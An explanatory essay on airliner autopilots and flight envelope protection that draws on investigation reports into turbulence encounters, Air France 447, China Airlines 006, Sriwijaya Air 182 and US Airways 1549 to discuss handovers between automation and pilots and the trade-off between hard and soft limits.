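On 21 May 2024, Singapore Airlines Flight 321, a Boeing 777 with 229 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet over southwest Myanmar with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. At 07:49:23 UTC the aircraft began to shake. Its speed rose to about Mach 0.88, just under the limit. The pilot monitoring extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, and the captain selected the turbulence speed and switched on the seat-belt sign.

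The aircraft was also rising, and the autopilot lowered the nose to bring it back to 37,000 feet. By 07:49:40 the nose was 5 degrees below the horizon, but the aircraft was still climbing at more than 2,000 feet per minute.

Singapore Airlines used a simulator to estimate the strength of the updraft. In still air, a 777 with its nose that low would descend at 6,000 to 7,000 feet per minute. Because the aircraft was climbing instead, the updraft must have been 8,000 to 9,000 feet per minute. Boeing separately estimated the updraft from the aircraft's recorded motion at about 150 feet per second, or 9,000 feet per minute.

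The flight recorder data in the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's report show what happened next.

| Time | Load | Altitude | Pitch | Autopilot and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:49:40 | +1.35 g | 37,228 ft | 5° down | On |
| 07:49:41 | Falls to −1.5 g within 0.6 seconds | 37,362 ft | 5° down, starting to rise | On; 8-pound pull on the right column |
| 07:49:43 | Back near +1 g | – | Level | Disengages as the pull reaches 30 pounds |
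| 07:49:46 | +1.76 g | 37,143 ft | Rising | Briefly on again; 8-pound push |
| 07:49:47 | – | – | 6.5° up, starting to fall | Disengages again with a 32-pound push |
| 07:49:58 | +0.52 g | 37,438 ft | 1.2° up | Off; highest point reached |
| 07:50:05 | About +1 g | 37,303 ft | 1.1° up | On, in altitude hold |

At −1.5 g, unsecured people and objects accelerate towards the ceiling, and they fall when the load turns positive again. One passenger died and 56 people were seriously injured, mostly in the head, neck and spine.

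The worst swing in load was over by the time manual flight began. The load fell by 2.85 g within 0.6 seconds, too quickly for a pilot to notice, decide what to do and move the controls. A pilot started to pull while the autopilot was still on, but by the time the pull disengaged it, the load was back near +1 g and the column had moved only about half a degree. The 21 seconds of manual flying could help the aircraft recover but came too late to prevent the drop.

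Taking over when the shaking began, 17 seconds before the drop, might not have helped either. If the pilots had held the nose level instead of letting the autopilot lower it, the aircraft would have climbed much faster, until it was rising with the air. In a steady updraft at about 1 g, the wing has its normal angle of attack whether the aircraft holds its altitude with the nose low or climbs with the nose level. When the updraft suddenly stops, the angle falls by the same amount in both cases.

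For an updraft of 150 feet per second, that amount is between 10 and 11 degrees, and the formula with the earlier round values gives a drop of about 2.1 g. The recorded drop was larger. The round values could explain part of the difference, and the aircraft may also have flown straight from rising air into sinking air. It covered only about 490 feet in those 0.6 seconds, so the edge of the updraft was sharp. Before the drop, the updraft had built up over many seconds and the aircraft had risen with it, so the load had not gone above +1.57 g.

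It is less clear how much the manual flying helped. The nose went from level to 6.5 degrees up within about four seconds of the disengagement. During this rise, the load reached +1.76 g and the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, came on briefly. The pull on the column probably contributed to both, although the air was still rough. The aircraft also reached its highest point during manual flight. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau judged the crew's actions understandable and appropriate, but its report contains no simulation of what the autopilot would have done if the pilots had left it engaged.

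### A blank radar display

The better chance of preventing the injuries came before the aircraft reached the updraft. The updraft probably came from a cloud whose top grew from about 27,500 feet to 40,000 feet in ten minutes. Both pilots said their displays showed no weather, and the captain had set his radar gain, or sensitivity, to maximum. About three and a half minutes after the turbulence began, the cockpit voice recorder captured him expressing surprise that the screen showed nothing.

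Four other crews in Myanmar's airspace at about that time saw weather on their displays and steered around it. Their aircraft had a different model of radar and flew at other altitudes and on other routes, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The accident aircraft's maintenance history is more troubling. In the month before the flight, other crews had twice reported that its right-hand radar system, the one in use that day, showed too little weather. Six days before the accident, a third crew reported that it showed none at all, although they could see storm clouds outside. When they switched to the left-hand system, the weather appeared.

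The radar produced no fault message on any of those three flights, and each time it passed the standard ground test, which cannot detect this kind of failure. The radar's manufacturer tested the parts after the accident and found no evidence that the system had missed any weather. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau still could not rule out that the radar had shown too little weather, or none, without any warning. The aircraft did not record what the screens displayed, so nobody can confirm whether this happened.

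Pilots normally take an empty radar screen to mean clear air ahead. If the radar can also go blank without a fault message, an empty screen could mean either clear air or a failed radar, and the crew can find out which only by looking outside or switching to the other system. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau has asked Boeing to give crews a way to check the radar in flight.

Even when the radar works, pilots have to tune it, scan up and down with it and interpret the picture correctly. Charalambides reports that a large share of turbulence events come from aircraft flying into storm clouds that the crew had not located or had not avoided by a wide enough margin.

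### Two encounters in June 2025

The clearest example of an autopilot being left to fly the aircraft comes from an Airbus A350 descending towards Shanghai on 27 June 2025. The crew had chosen a gap about 20 nautical miles wide between two storm cells. When they came out of a layer of cloud, they found the left-hand cell much closer than expected. The captain immediately turned the heading target away from it, without waiting for air traffic control's approval.

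The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *A350-900, Registration 9V-SMB Turbulence Event* (2026) describes a flight in which the autopilot stayed engaged throughout the turbulence and corrected the changes in attitude. About five seconds after the crew radioed to request a turn, the load swung from +1.78 g to −0.02 g in three-quarters of a second, then peaked at +2.63 g. The aircraft was stable again about five seconds later.

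The pilots did not take over from the autopilot, and there is no sign that they needed to. But the autopilot did not prevent injuries. A cabin crew member packing away drinks broke an ankle, and five others had minor injuries. All 171 passengers, whom the captain had told to sit down, were unhurt. The investigators pointed out that the pilots had chosen the gap about five minutes before reaching it and could have told the cabin crew to sit down then as well.

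In an earlier encounter, on 9 June, a Boeing 787 flown by Scoot was cruising at 39,000 feet on its way to Guangzhou. The crew saw the speed slowly rising and selected the turbulence speed, Mach 0.84 on this type. Over the next 32 seconds, the load varied between +0.39 g and +2.25 g. The co-pilot briefly extended the speed brakes, and the aircraft strayed 200 feet from its altitude. One cabin crew member was seriously hurt. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *B787-8 Registration 9V-OFI Turbulence Event* (2026) does not state whether the autopilot stayed on, so the case is not evidence for or against taking over. Here too, the captain had switched on the seat-belt sign but had no time to tell the cabin crew to sit down.

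On both flights, an earlier announcement would probably have helped more than any control input. IFALPA's *Turbulence injury mitigation* cites a US study of turbulence accidents from 2009 to 2018 in which only one of 123 seriously injured passengers was documented as wearing a seat belt.

### A takeover that nobody noticed

On 22 July 2011, an Air France Airbus A340 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the North Atlantic when a 25-knot headwind gust pushed its speed from Mach 0.83 to 0.87. The overspeed warning sounded. Three seconds later, the pilot monitoring pressed the autopilot disconnect button on his sidestick, then pulled the stick back for six seconds, at one point three-quarters of the way. Afterwards, he did not remember doing this. BEA thinks it was probably a reflex.

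Rising gusts, the pull and the speed brakes together raised the nose to about 12 degrees, and the climb reached 5,700 feet per minute. The captain had turned to put down his meal tray and then dropped the handset he wanted for an announcement, which the other pilot made instead. The crew noticed that the speed was low and selected a higher target speed, and later full thrust. The aircraft peaked at about 38,150 feet, where its speed had fallen to Mach 0.66. BEA found that without the envelope protection, which limited the angle of attack, the aircraft would have kept climbing until the stall warning sounded.

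For about a minute and a half, neither pilot knew that the autopilot was off. The A340's sound for a deliberate disconnection lasts at most 1.5 seconds, and it never played because the overspeed warning had priority. The mode display changed and an amber message appeared, but the pilots were looking elsewhere and the shaking made the instruments hard to read. The Saab crew near Sumburgh had made the opposite mistake, believing that the autopilot was off when it was on. In both cases, the cockpit indications were not enough to correct the pilots' mistake.

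This is the only event in the group with a direct test of leaving the autopilot connected. At BEA's request, Airbus simulated the encounter without the disconnection. In the simulation, the autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft gained about 200 feet, instead of more than 3,000. The takeover clearly did harm, though much of it came about because the pilots did not know they had to fly. They would have found out if they had checked that the autopilot was engaged, as the Air France checklist requires.

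### When the autopilot disengages first

Turbulence can also cause the autopilot to disconnect without the pilots choosing it. On 27 February 2012, another Air France crew flew an Airbus A330 into a fast-growing storm cell at 36,000 feet over Tanzania on a moonless night. According to BEA's *Strong turbulence in cruise, momentary loss of control of the flight path* (2014), the autopilot disconnected because the angle of attack had become too high. The threshold for the aircraft's envelope protection was then between 4 and 5 degrees. If the wing normally cruises at about 2.5 degrees, as the 777's did over Myanmar, an updraft of around 30 feet per second is enough to use up most of the margin between that angle and the threshold.

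The captain announced that the autopilot was off and took the controls. He mainly pushed the nose down, at one point for ten seconds without a break, yet the aircraft climbed at up to 8,500 feet per minute and reached 38,000 feet. He said the shaking made every instrument unreadable and the noise kept the pilots from communicating. By his account, he thought they were climbing while the co-pilot thought they were descending. The co-pilot said he concentrated on power, attitude and airspeed, and was surprised to learn afterwards that they had climbed more than 2,000 feet.

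This takeover was necessary and quite different from the one on the A340. The captain knew he was flying, and his inputs opposed the climb but could not stop it. Airbus found that the aircraft had stayed within its flight envelope throughout, and only two people had minor injuries. Even so, the captain was in a weak position to fly by hand. The loss of Air France 447 in 2009 had also begun with an autopilot disconnection at night and an unintended climb.

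When the captain tried to re-engage the autopilot during the turbulence, it engaged for less than two seconds, and he believed the attempt had failed. The autopilot's computer had rejected the data from the inertial units, which measure the aircraft's attitude and motion, and disconnected it. The second flight guidance computer also rejected its data, so the autothrust disconnected and the steering cues disappeared from the displays. BEA could not establish why the computers had rejected the data.

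## When sensors fail and the autopilot hands the aircraft back

An autopilot relies on sensors for speed, altitude and attitude. When the readings disagree and the computers cannot determine which is right, the autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to fly. The handover is abrupt and often brings several alarms and a change in how the aircraft responds to the controls. Other faults grow slowly, and the autopilot corrects for them until it can correct no further. The pilots may then have only seconds to deal with a problem that has been building for a minute or more.

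### How three airspeeds become none

An autopilot that disconnects on its own should not be an emergency in itself, according to *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) from the online safety library SKYbrary. Many airliners are allowed to depart with the autopilot out of order. Under many checklists, the crew waits a few seconds after a disconnection and then tries to re-engage the autopilot. A disconnection is more dangerous if nobody notices it, as in the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami, or if the same fault has disabled other systems.

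A loss of airspeed data is a fault of the second kind. The Airbus A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the airflow. The aircraft's motion raises the pressure inside the tube (Pt) above the static pressure of the surrounding air (Ps), which separate sensors measure. The ratio of the two gives the Mach number, M:

Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 × M²)^3.5

The pressure in the tube is 52 percent above the static pressure at Mach 0.8, but only 6 percent above it at Mach 0.3. If ice crystals clog the tube and most of the extra pressure disappears, the computers calculate a low speed, however fast the aircraft is flying.

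BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on the loss of Air France 447, gives the example of an aircraft flying at 35,000 feet and a true Mach 0.8. When ice brings the calculated Mach number down to 0.3, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97. The indicated altitude also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure. The ice leaves no visible trace on the outside of the probe and usually clears within a minute or two.

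Each of the three probes supplies its own air data computer, and the flight control computers compare the results. They normally use the middle value. If the three speeds are 275, 273 and 120 knots, they reject the 120 because it is too far from the other two, and then average the remaining pair. If one of that pair later drops to 150 knots, the average would be about 60 knots wrong, and the two numbers alone don't show which is correct. The computers therefore reject both and change to a control law that does not depend on airspeed in the same way. They also change law if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

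The autopilot's computers apply a similar test, requiring at least two valid sources of air data and two of inertial data. With fewer of either, the autopilot and autothrust disconnect, and the flight director's steering bars disappear.

Comparing sensors protects well against one bad probe but poorly against a cause that affects all of them, such as icing, because three probes on the same aircraft fly through the same conditions.

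### What the pilots take over

When the autopilot disconnects on the A330, it sets off a "cavalry charge" sound and a red warning. If the autothrust also disconnects, an amber message appears, the engines stay locked at their last thrust, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses the autothrust disconnect button.

The stick also works differently. In normal law, moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. In alternate 2, the Airbus law that follows a loss of airspeed data, the same movement directly moves the roll controls. In pitch, the stick works much as before, but the computers no longer stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, and a stall warning replaces that protection.

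The aircraft may also be out of trim, as it was near Sumburgh. SKYbrary warns that the fault that disconnects the autopilot may include runaway trim, and that by the time a cut-out stops it, the pilots may barely be able to control the aircraft.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists a "late or bumpy" transfer of control among the conditions that can turn a minor event into a serious one. A late transfer leaves the pilots little time, speed or height. In a bumpy one, the aircraft lurches because a correction suddenly disappears, or the pilots abruptly face new rules and a set of alarms. Woods and Sarter also observe that trouble increases the need to monitor, communicate and interpret information, so awkward automation adds most to the workload when the crew has the least capacity to spare.

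### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The one in the right-hand seat was the pilot flying. They had just turned about 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed to about Mach 0.8.

BEA's account, with times in UTC, gives this sequence:

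| Time | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft | Autopilot and then autothrust disconnect; the left-hand speed falls from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | About 37,000 ft | The left-hand speed becomes valid again, at 223 knots |
| 02:10:51 | Climbing | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
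| About 02:11:06 | Near 38,000 ft | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 02:11:42 | About 35,000 ft, falling | The captain returns; the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 02:12:17 | Falling | The pilot flying pushes the nose down; the stall warning returns |
| 02:14:28 | Sea level | Impact |

The aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected, but it soon began to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved the stick left and back. He then made rapid roll inputs, almost from one stop to the other, while his nose-up input raised the pitch from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees in ten seconds.

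That climb slowed the aircraft. By conservation of energy, an aircraft flying at Mach 0.8 at this height loses about a sixth of its true speed if it gains 3,000 feet without extra thrust. The indicated speed falls further because the air is thinner. The margin before a stall warning was already small, because at Mach 0.8 the A330's warning sounds when the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees higher than in normal cruise. The warning sounded twice, briefly, soon after the first pull.

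The pilot monitoring saw the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying pushed forward, and by 02:10:49 the pitch was just above 6 degrees and the roll was under control. The aircraft was slow but had not stalled. Two seconds later, the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled back again, although he needed to lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack. Unlike the trim near Sumburgh, which had worked against the pilots, the automatic trim here followed his inputs and reinforced the error. Within about a minute, it moved the horizontal tail from 3 degrees nose-up to 13, where it stayed until impact.

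The left-hand speed was wrong for only 29 seconds. The right-hand speed, which the recorder did not store, became valid again about a minute after the disconnection. The aircraft then flew on for more than three minutes. The speeds later became invalid again because the aircraft had stalled and air was reaching the probes from far below rather than from ahead.

The last recorded values were a pitch of 16 degrees nose-up, a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute and a ground speed of 107 knots. That descent rate is about 108 knots straight down, so, ignoring wind, the aircraft was descending at about 45 degrees below the horizontal. The wing was meeting the air at roughly 60 degrees, although the pitch alone would have suggested a climb.

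### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, since the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle accurately. Airbus designed this logic to prevent false warnings, and it makes sense on the ground or at very low speed.

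In a deep stall at 35,000 feet, the warning was silent while the pilot flying held the nose up, because the measured speed was too low. When he lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid, and the warning sounded again, so the right action seemed to set it off. No recording can show how much this influenced him, and he had already pulled back on the stick through most of the 54 seconds of warning. But it made the stall harder for the three pilots to diagnose after the captain came back.

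Near the end, both co-pilots moved their sidesticks at the same time. The two sticks are not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

### A drill that needed no airspeed

In the drill for unreliable airspeed, the crew switches off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, sets a known pitch and thrust, and holds them while working out which instruments to trust. This works because a given pitch and thrust produce a predictable speed at a known weight and altitude. The A330's first settings above 10,000 feet were 5 degrees nose-up and climb thrust. A table then gave more exact values for level flight.

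Flight 447 already had nearly the right settings. Its pitch had been about 2.5 degrees, and the thrust lock was holding the engines at the autothrust's last setting. If the pilot flying had kept that pitch and left the thrust levers alone, the aircraft would probably have stayed fairly close to its altitude and speed until the ice cleared. A computer with good attitude data could in principle do the same, but the A330's autopilot was not designed to, so the task passed to a pilot who was probably startled by the disconnection.

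BEA lists the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure among the events that led to the accident. The pilots noticed the loss, and the pilot monitoring mentioned it within 11 seconds, correctly adding that the control law had changed. He then read the messages on the warning screen in a disorganised way. Messages such as "autopilot off", "autothrust off" and "thrust locked" list the functions that have stopped working, but don't indicate that the airspeed is false or which procedure to use.

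A complete lack of training does not explain it. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, the pilot flying only four months before the accident. But the Air France courses that qualified them on the Airbus A320, in 1998, 2001 and 2004, had not included the exercise. The captain had also practised it in 1997 at another airline, Air Inter, in a simulator session that included a study of flight at 35,000 feet, but the co-pilots' records list nothing similar.

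Some cockpit indications may also have encouraged the pilot to pull the nose up. The false drop in altitude could have prompted a small climb, though nothing close to 11 degrees of pitch. Pilots also tend to see overspeed as a grave danger, which BEA attributes partly to training about hazards that modern airliners generally no longer have. A pilot who has lost the speed display and fears going too fast has a reason to raise the nose.

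The flight directors added another false cue. The crew never switched them off, and the steering bars disappeared and reappeared several times as the computers lost and regained valid data. When the bars return this way, the active vertical mode is vertical speed, and if that mode takes the current rate of climb as its target, the bars direct the pilot to keep climbing. The first steps of the drill would have removed the bars, so those steps mattered even for a pilot who did not remember the exact pitch.

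### When the autopilot hides a growing fault

Suppose a fault starts pushing an aircraft into a slight roll, and the autopilot has to turn the control wheel one more degree every three seconds to keep the wings level. If it can turn the wheel at most 20 degrees, the flight path looks normal for a minute. Then the autopilot reaches its limit and the aircraft starts to roll, although the fault is growing no faster than before.

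A pilot who disconnects the autopilot at 50 seconds is not much better off. The autopilot was holding almost 17 degrees of wheel. If the pilot lets the wheel return to the centre, that correction disappears at once and the aircraft lurches. To avoid this, the pilot needs to know how much correction the autopilot was applying and in which direction.

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how a 747SP almost crashed on 19 February 1985. Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its right outboard engine lost power. The greater thrust on the left pushed the nose to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but in cruise the autopilot could use only the roll controls. It kept the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel further and further left while the aircraft slowed.

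The captain, concentrating on the falling speed, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, and the 747 rolled over to the right and dived. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. The load reached 5.1 g during the dive, according to This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*. All 274 people on board survived.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. That fairly describes what he did, but the autopilot had also removed the clearest sign of trouble, a bank that would have grown as the aircraft lost speed. The most informative indication left was the position of the control wheel.

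### Sriwijaya Air 182

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 was climbing out of Jakarta in daylight with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. Near 8,000 feet, the crew selected vertical speed mode, so the autothrottle stopped holding climb thrust and began to control speed, which required less power. Friction or binding in the mechanism kept the right thrust lever from moving, so the autothrottle pulled the left one further and further back to compensate.

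SKYbrary's *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021* gives the figures from the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator. The right engine's fan speed, a measure of thrust, stayed at about 92 percent throughout.

| Point in the flight | Left fan speed | Left lever angle | Flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 8,000 ft | 91.8% | 46° | Climbing |
| 8,800 ft | 86.4% | 39° | Climbing |
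| 1,000 ft below the selected altitude | 72.7% | 25° | Turning right |
| 10,450 ft | 59.3% | 17.6° | Wings level, 29° short of the selected heading |
| Just after the highest point, about 10,700 ft | 35.1% | 9.3° | Banked 37° left, descending |

The autopilot held the control wheel to the right to make a right turn, but the uneven thrust overcame it. The crew first showed signs of recognising a problem when an automatic voice called "bank angle" at 37 degrees. The captain pressed the trim switch, which on this aircraft disconnects the autopilot, and turned the wheel to the left for four seconds. The bank increased to about 49 degrees. He then turned the wheel hard to the right, but the aircraft did not recover, and all 62 people on board died.

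KNKT thinks the pilot may have believed the aircraft was banking too far to the right. He had ordered a right turn, the wheel was turned right, and the "bank angle" warning did not indicate a direction. The attitude display showed the direction, but the evidence suggests that neither pilot was watching it.

The 737's autothrottle computer had a monitor that should have disengaged the autothrottle. It compared the thrust of the two engines and used the position of the spoilers, wing panels that help the aircraft roll, to gauge how much the controls were countering uneven thrust. Investigators believe the spoiler signal was too low, as FlightGlobal (2022) also reports, so the autothrottle disconnected only after the captain had taken over and the left lever had reached idle.

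The aircraft's maintenance logs contained 65 reports of autothrottle problems since 2013, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022), which adds that a 737 may depart without a working autothrottle. Mechanics often cleaned the electrical connectors or replaced parts that turned out to be sound. The aircraft also recorded seven cases of uneven thrust levers that no pilot entered in the technical log. In one, on 15 March 2020, the aircraft rolled as far as 41 degrees to the left, with the same captain in command.

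KNKT concluded that the pilots should have had enough time to notice the uneven levers and the wrong turn. It suggested that they monitored the aircraft less closely because they were complacent about the automation and expected the aircraft to be turning right as ordered. The levers were in plain view, and weather along the flight path was not a factor. But Woods and Sarter caution that reviewers who know the outcome can easily pick out the one reading that mattered. The crew were also dealing with a new heading, a new altitude and radio calls, and the autopilot was still turning the aircraft in the correct direction until about 20 seconds before the voice alert.

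### A signal before the limit

Woods and Sarter propose that automation signal when it is having difficulty, before it reaches its limit and disengages. The FAA's "bark before bite" alert follows the same idea. On Sriwijaya 182, an alert triggered when the thrust levers were 20 degrees apart would have sounded about half a minute before the bank-angle warning, while the aircraft was still turning right. The crew could then have switched off the autothrottle and matched the levers by hand. An alert at 7 degrees would have given them about half a minute more.

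An alert set to sound earlier would also sound more often when nothing serious was wrong. Thrust levers rarely match exactly, and autopilots hold steady corrections for ordinary reasons such as slightly uneven fuel or engines. If a dangerous case occurs once in a million flights and the alert sounds needlessly once in a thousand, crews will hear about a thousand needless alerts for every one that matters, and many will learn to silence the alert.

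Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of trouble, but a condition that makes sense on an ordinary flight can delay or block the response to a real problem. The 737's monitor checked the spoilers as well as the thrust, and a bad spoiler signal delayed its response. The A330's stall warning required a minimum airspeed, and it stopped sounding in the deepest part of the stall.

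An alert that the crew considers a nuisance can still be useful to mechanics. None of the seven earlier lever events on the Sriwijaya aircraft led to a crash, so a pilot might have dismissed an alert on each of those flights. But seven logged alerts would have pointed mechanics to the thrust levers far more clearly than another report of autothrottle trouble. This is a good argument for using a graded signal for slow faults, with a quiet indication that the system also records for maintenance, followed by a loud alert when the autopilot or autothrottle nears its limit.

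The changes after the accident focused on the existing monitor. The FAA gave operators 250 flight hours to inspect the system that senses spoiler and aileron positions, and required them to test it again at least every 2,000 flight hours. These checks make the autothrottle more likely to disengage in time, but they do not give the crew an earlier warning.

An early warning would have helped the crew of Air France 447 much less. Ice made the left-hand airspeed reading collapse within seconds, so there was no long period of the autopilot compensating for a problem that a warning could have flagged. The crew needed a message that the airspeed was unreliable, along with the pitch and thrust to hold.

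## When the computer may overrule the pilot

The pilots of Air France 447 were able to stall their A330 only because the loss of airspeed data had removed the computers' limit on the angle of attack. Airbus has built this kind of limit, which engineers call a hard limit, into its fly-by-wire airliners since the A320. The Boeing 777 instead has soft limits, which make the controls heavier as the plane nears a limit but still let a pilot exceed it by using more force.

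### What the stick cannot do in normal law

When everything is working, an Airbus flies in normal law. The ordinary certification rules did not foresee an airliner that limits its own pilot, so the FAA (2014) wrote special conditions for the Airbus A350. The main limits are:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load, flaps and slats retracted | +2.5 g to −1 g |
| Load, flaps or slats extended | +2 g to 0 g |
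| Pitch | 30° nose-up to 15° nose-down |
| Bank | 67° either way |

The FAA was concerned that the limits might be too tight, so the load figures are the minimum the computers must allow. The bank limit follows from these figures. In a level turn, the load is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.5 g at 66 degrees and 2 g at 60. The FAA therefore requires that a pilot be able to reach 66 degrees with the flaps up and 60 with them down. Beyond 33 degrees, the pilot must hold the stick to the side to maintain the bank. According to the training notes *A320 Flight Control Laws*, an A320 rolls back to 33 degrees if the pilot lets go.

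The angle-of-attack limit changes what the stick controls. On the A320, once the angle passes a threshold, the stick's position sets the angle of attack directly, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Releasing the stick returns the wing to the threshold angle, and gently pulling it all the way back raises the angle no further than the allowed maximum. Some Airbus types also add thrust automatically when the angle gets too high.

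When a 777 pilot approaches a limit, the controls get heavier and the plane gives sound and light warnings, according to Aviation Today (1999). If the pilot rolls too far, a motor turns the wheel back, but the pilot can overpower it. Embraer, a smaller manufacturer, also has a limit that pilots cannot override, on the angle of attack of its 190-300, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017).

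### How the limits fall away

According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), normal law survives any single failure, but several failures together can remove it. FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320* describes what happens on that aircraft. Certain double or triple failures put the aircraft in alternate law, and direct law results mainly from the loss of two or three inertial units. If all electrical power fails, the pilots have only the trim wheel and the rudder pedals.

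Alternate law keeps the load limit but removes the hard limit on angle of attack. Depending on the failure, the computers may still push the nose down gently as the aircraft nears a stall, but the pilot can override that push. An Airbus in this state has something close to a Boeing's soft limit. After worse failures, only the stall warning remains. In direct law, the stick position directly sets the position of the control surfaces, there are no limits, and the pilots must trim by hand.

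The computers also drop most limits if the aircraft is far outside its normal range, for instance banked beyond 125 degrees or with its nose more than 30 degrees down. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law* lists load protection as the only limit that stays. A limit meant to prevent steep banks could get in the way of a pilot trying to roll out of one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR require that protections not hinder recovery from an abnormal attitude.

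A crew can force alternate law by switching off two of the three air data computers, which has the same effect as two failures. Crews have needed to do this when a false reading triggered a protection.

Because the laws change, a pull on the stick that is right under one law can be fatal under another, even though the stick feels the same in both. Airbus (2023) tells pilots who must avoid terrain or another aircraft to pull the stick fully back without hesitation and rely on the angle-of-attack limit. But if a stall warning sounds, they must start the stall recovery immediately, since the aircraft may have dropped into a law without that limit.

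### Full stick or a last resort

The best argument for hard limits is the emergency escape. Suppose a ground-proximity alarm sounds at 250 knots. If the aircraft pulls 2.5 g, its path bends upward by about 6.6 degrees per second. If the pilot stops at 1.8 g for fear of overstressing the aircraft, the path bends by only about 3.5 degrees per second. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once and get close to the aircraft's best performance without having to judge where the limit is. The FAA accepts that pilots may use full stick more freely when they know the computers are protecting the structure.

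The argument for soft limits is that they let pilots use the structure's reserve strength. Designers add a 50 percent safety factor to the 2.5 g limit, so an airliner should withstand nearly 3.8 g, though it may be left bent. The FAA notes that some pilots are used to having this reserve for extreme emergencies, such as recovering from an upset or avoiding a collision. China Airlines 006 reached 5.1 g, twice what an Airbus in normal law would have allowed, although the Airbus bank limit might also have prevented the dive.

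However, the reserve is only available at high speed. The greatest load a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of the speed. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, a typical margin on approach, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, before the aircraft can reach the load limit. The aircraft has to be flying at about 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g, and at more than 1.9 times to reach 3.75 g.

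A hard limit on angle of attack is easier to defend than one on load. Past the critical angle the wing produces less lift, so a pilot gains nothing by overriding a limit that is set in the right place and works from correct readings. The remaining doubts are whether the readings are correct and whether the software lets the pilot go all the way to the limit.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from LaGuardia in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the captain ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived.

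Immediately after the bird strike, the captain used his own judgement and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a generator. The checklist would have reached that step too late. The NTSB found that without that power the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law, the mode in which the computers protect against a stall. The captain needed that protection about three minutes later.

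The aircraft was at or slightly below the lowest selectable speed for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 feet, though the pilot believed he was keeping a safe margin. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of these alerts sounded below 300 feet. From 150 feet down to the water, the aircraft was in angle-of-attack protection.

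Below 100 feet the captain pulled the stick further and further back to slow the descent, and in the last 50 feet he held it all the way back. The plane hit the water at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees. The maximum for that weight and flap setting was 17.5, so at least 3.5 degrees went unused.

*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes the NTSB's performance study as finding that a term in the flight software weakened the response to the captain's pull. The term damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. The pitch rose from 9.5 degrees to 11, then settled back to 9.5, although the stick was fully aft for the last two seconds. A contributor to the thread objects that a phugoid has no time to develop just before touchdown, which seems a fair criticism.

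A rough calculation shows how much the missing 3.5 degrees might have slowed the descent. The aircraft hit the water while descending at 750 feet per minute, or 12.5 feet per second. If each extra degree had added about 4 percent to the lift, all 3.5 would have added 0.14 g. Over two seconds, that would have slowed the descent by about 9 feet per second. The true gain would have been considerably smaller, because the nose takes time to rise and lift grows more slowly near the stall.

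The NTSB concluded that the software had limited the nose-up response, but also that the aircraft had provided "maximum performance for the weight and configuration at that time." These statements are hard to reconcile unless "maximum performance" means the most that the control law allowed at that moment. The FAA is more critical of the software. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, its lessons-learned account of the accident, says that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before touchdown.

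Supporters of hard limits can still point out that a pilot under enormous stress, flying too slowly and without engines, pulled the stick all the way back and did not stall. In an aircraft without the limit, the same pull might have caused a stall and a drop from 50 feet. Supporters of soft limits can reply that the captain would have felt that he was slow through a heavier control column. The A320 gives no such cue, and more speed would have allowed him a better flare. No simulation of the flight with soft limits resolves the disagreement.

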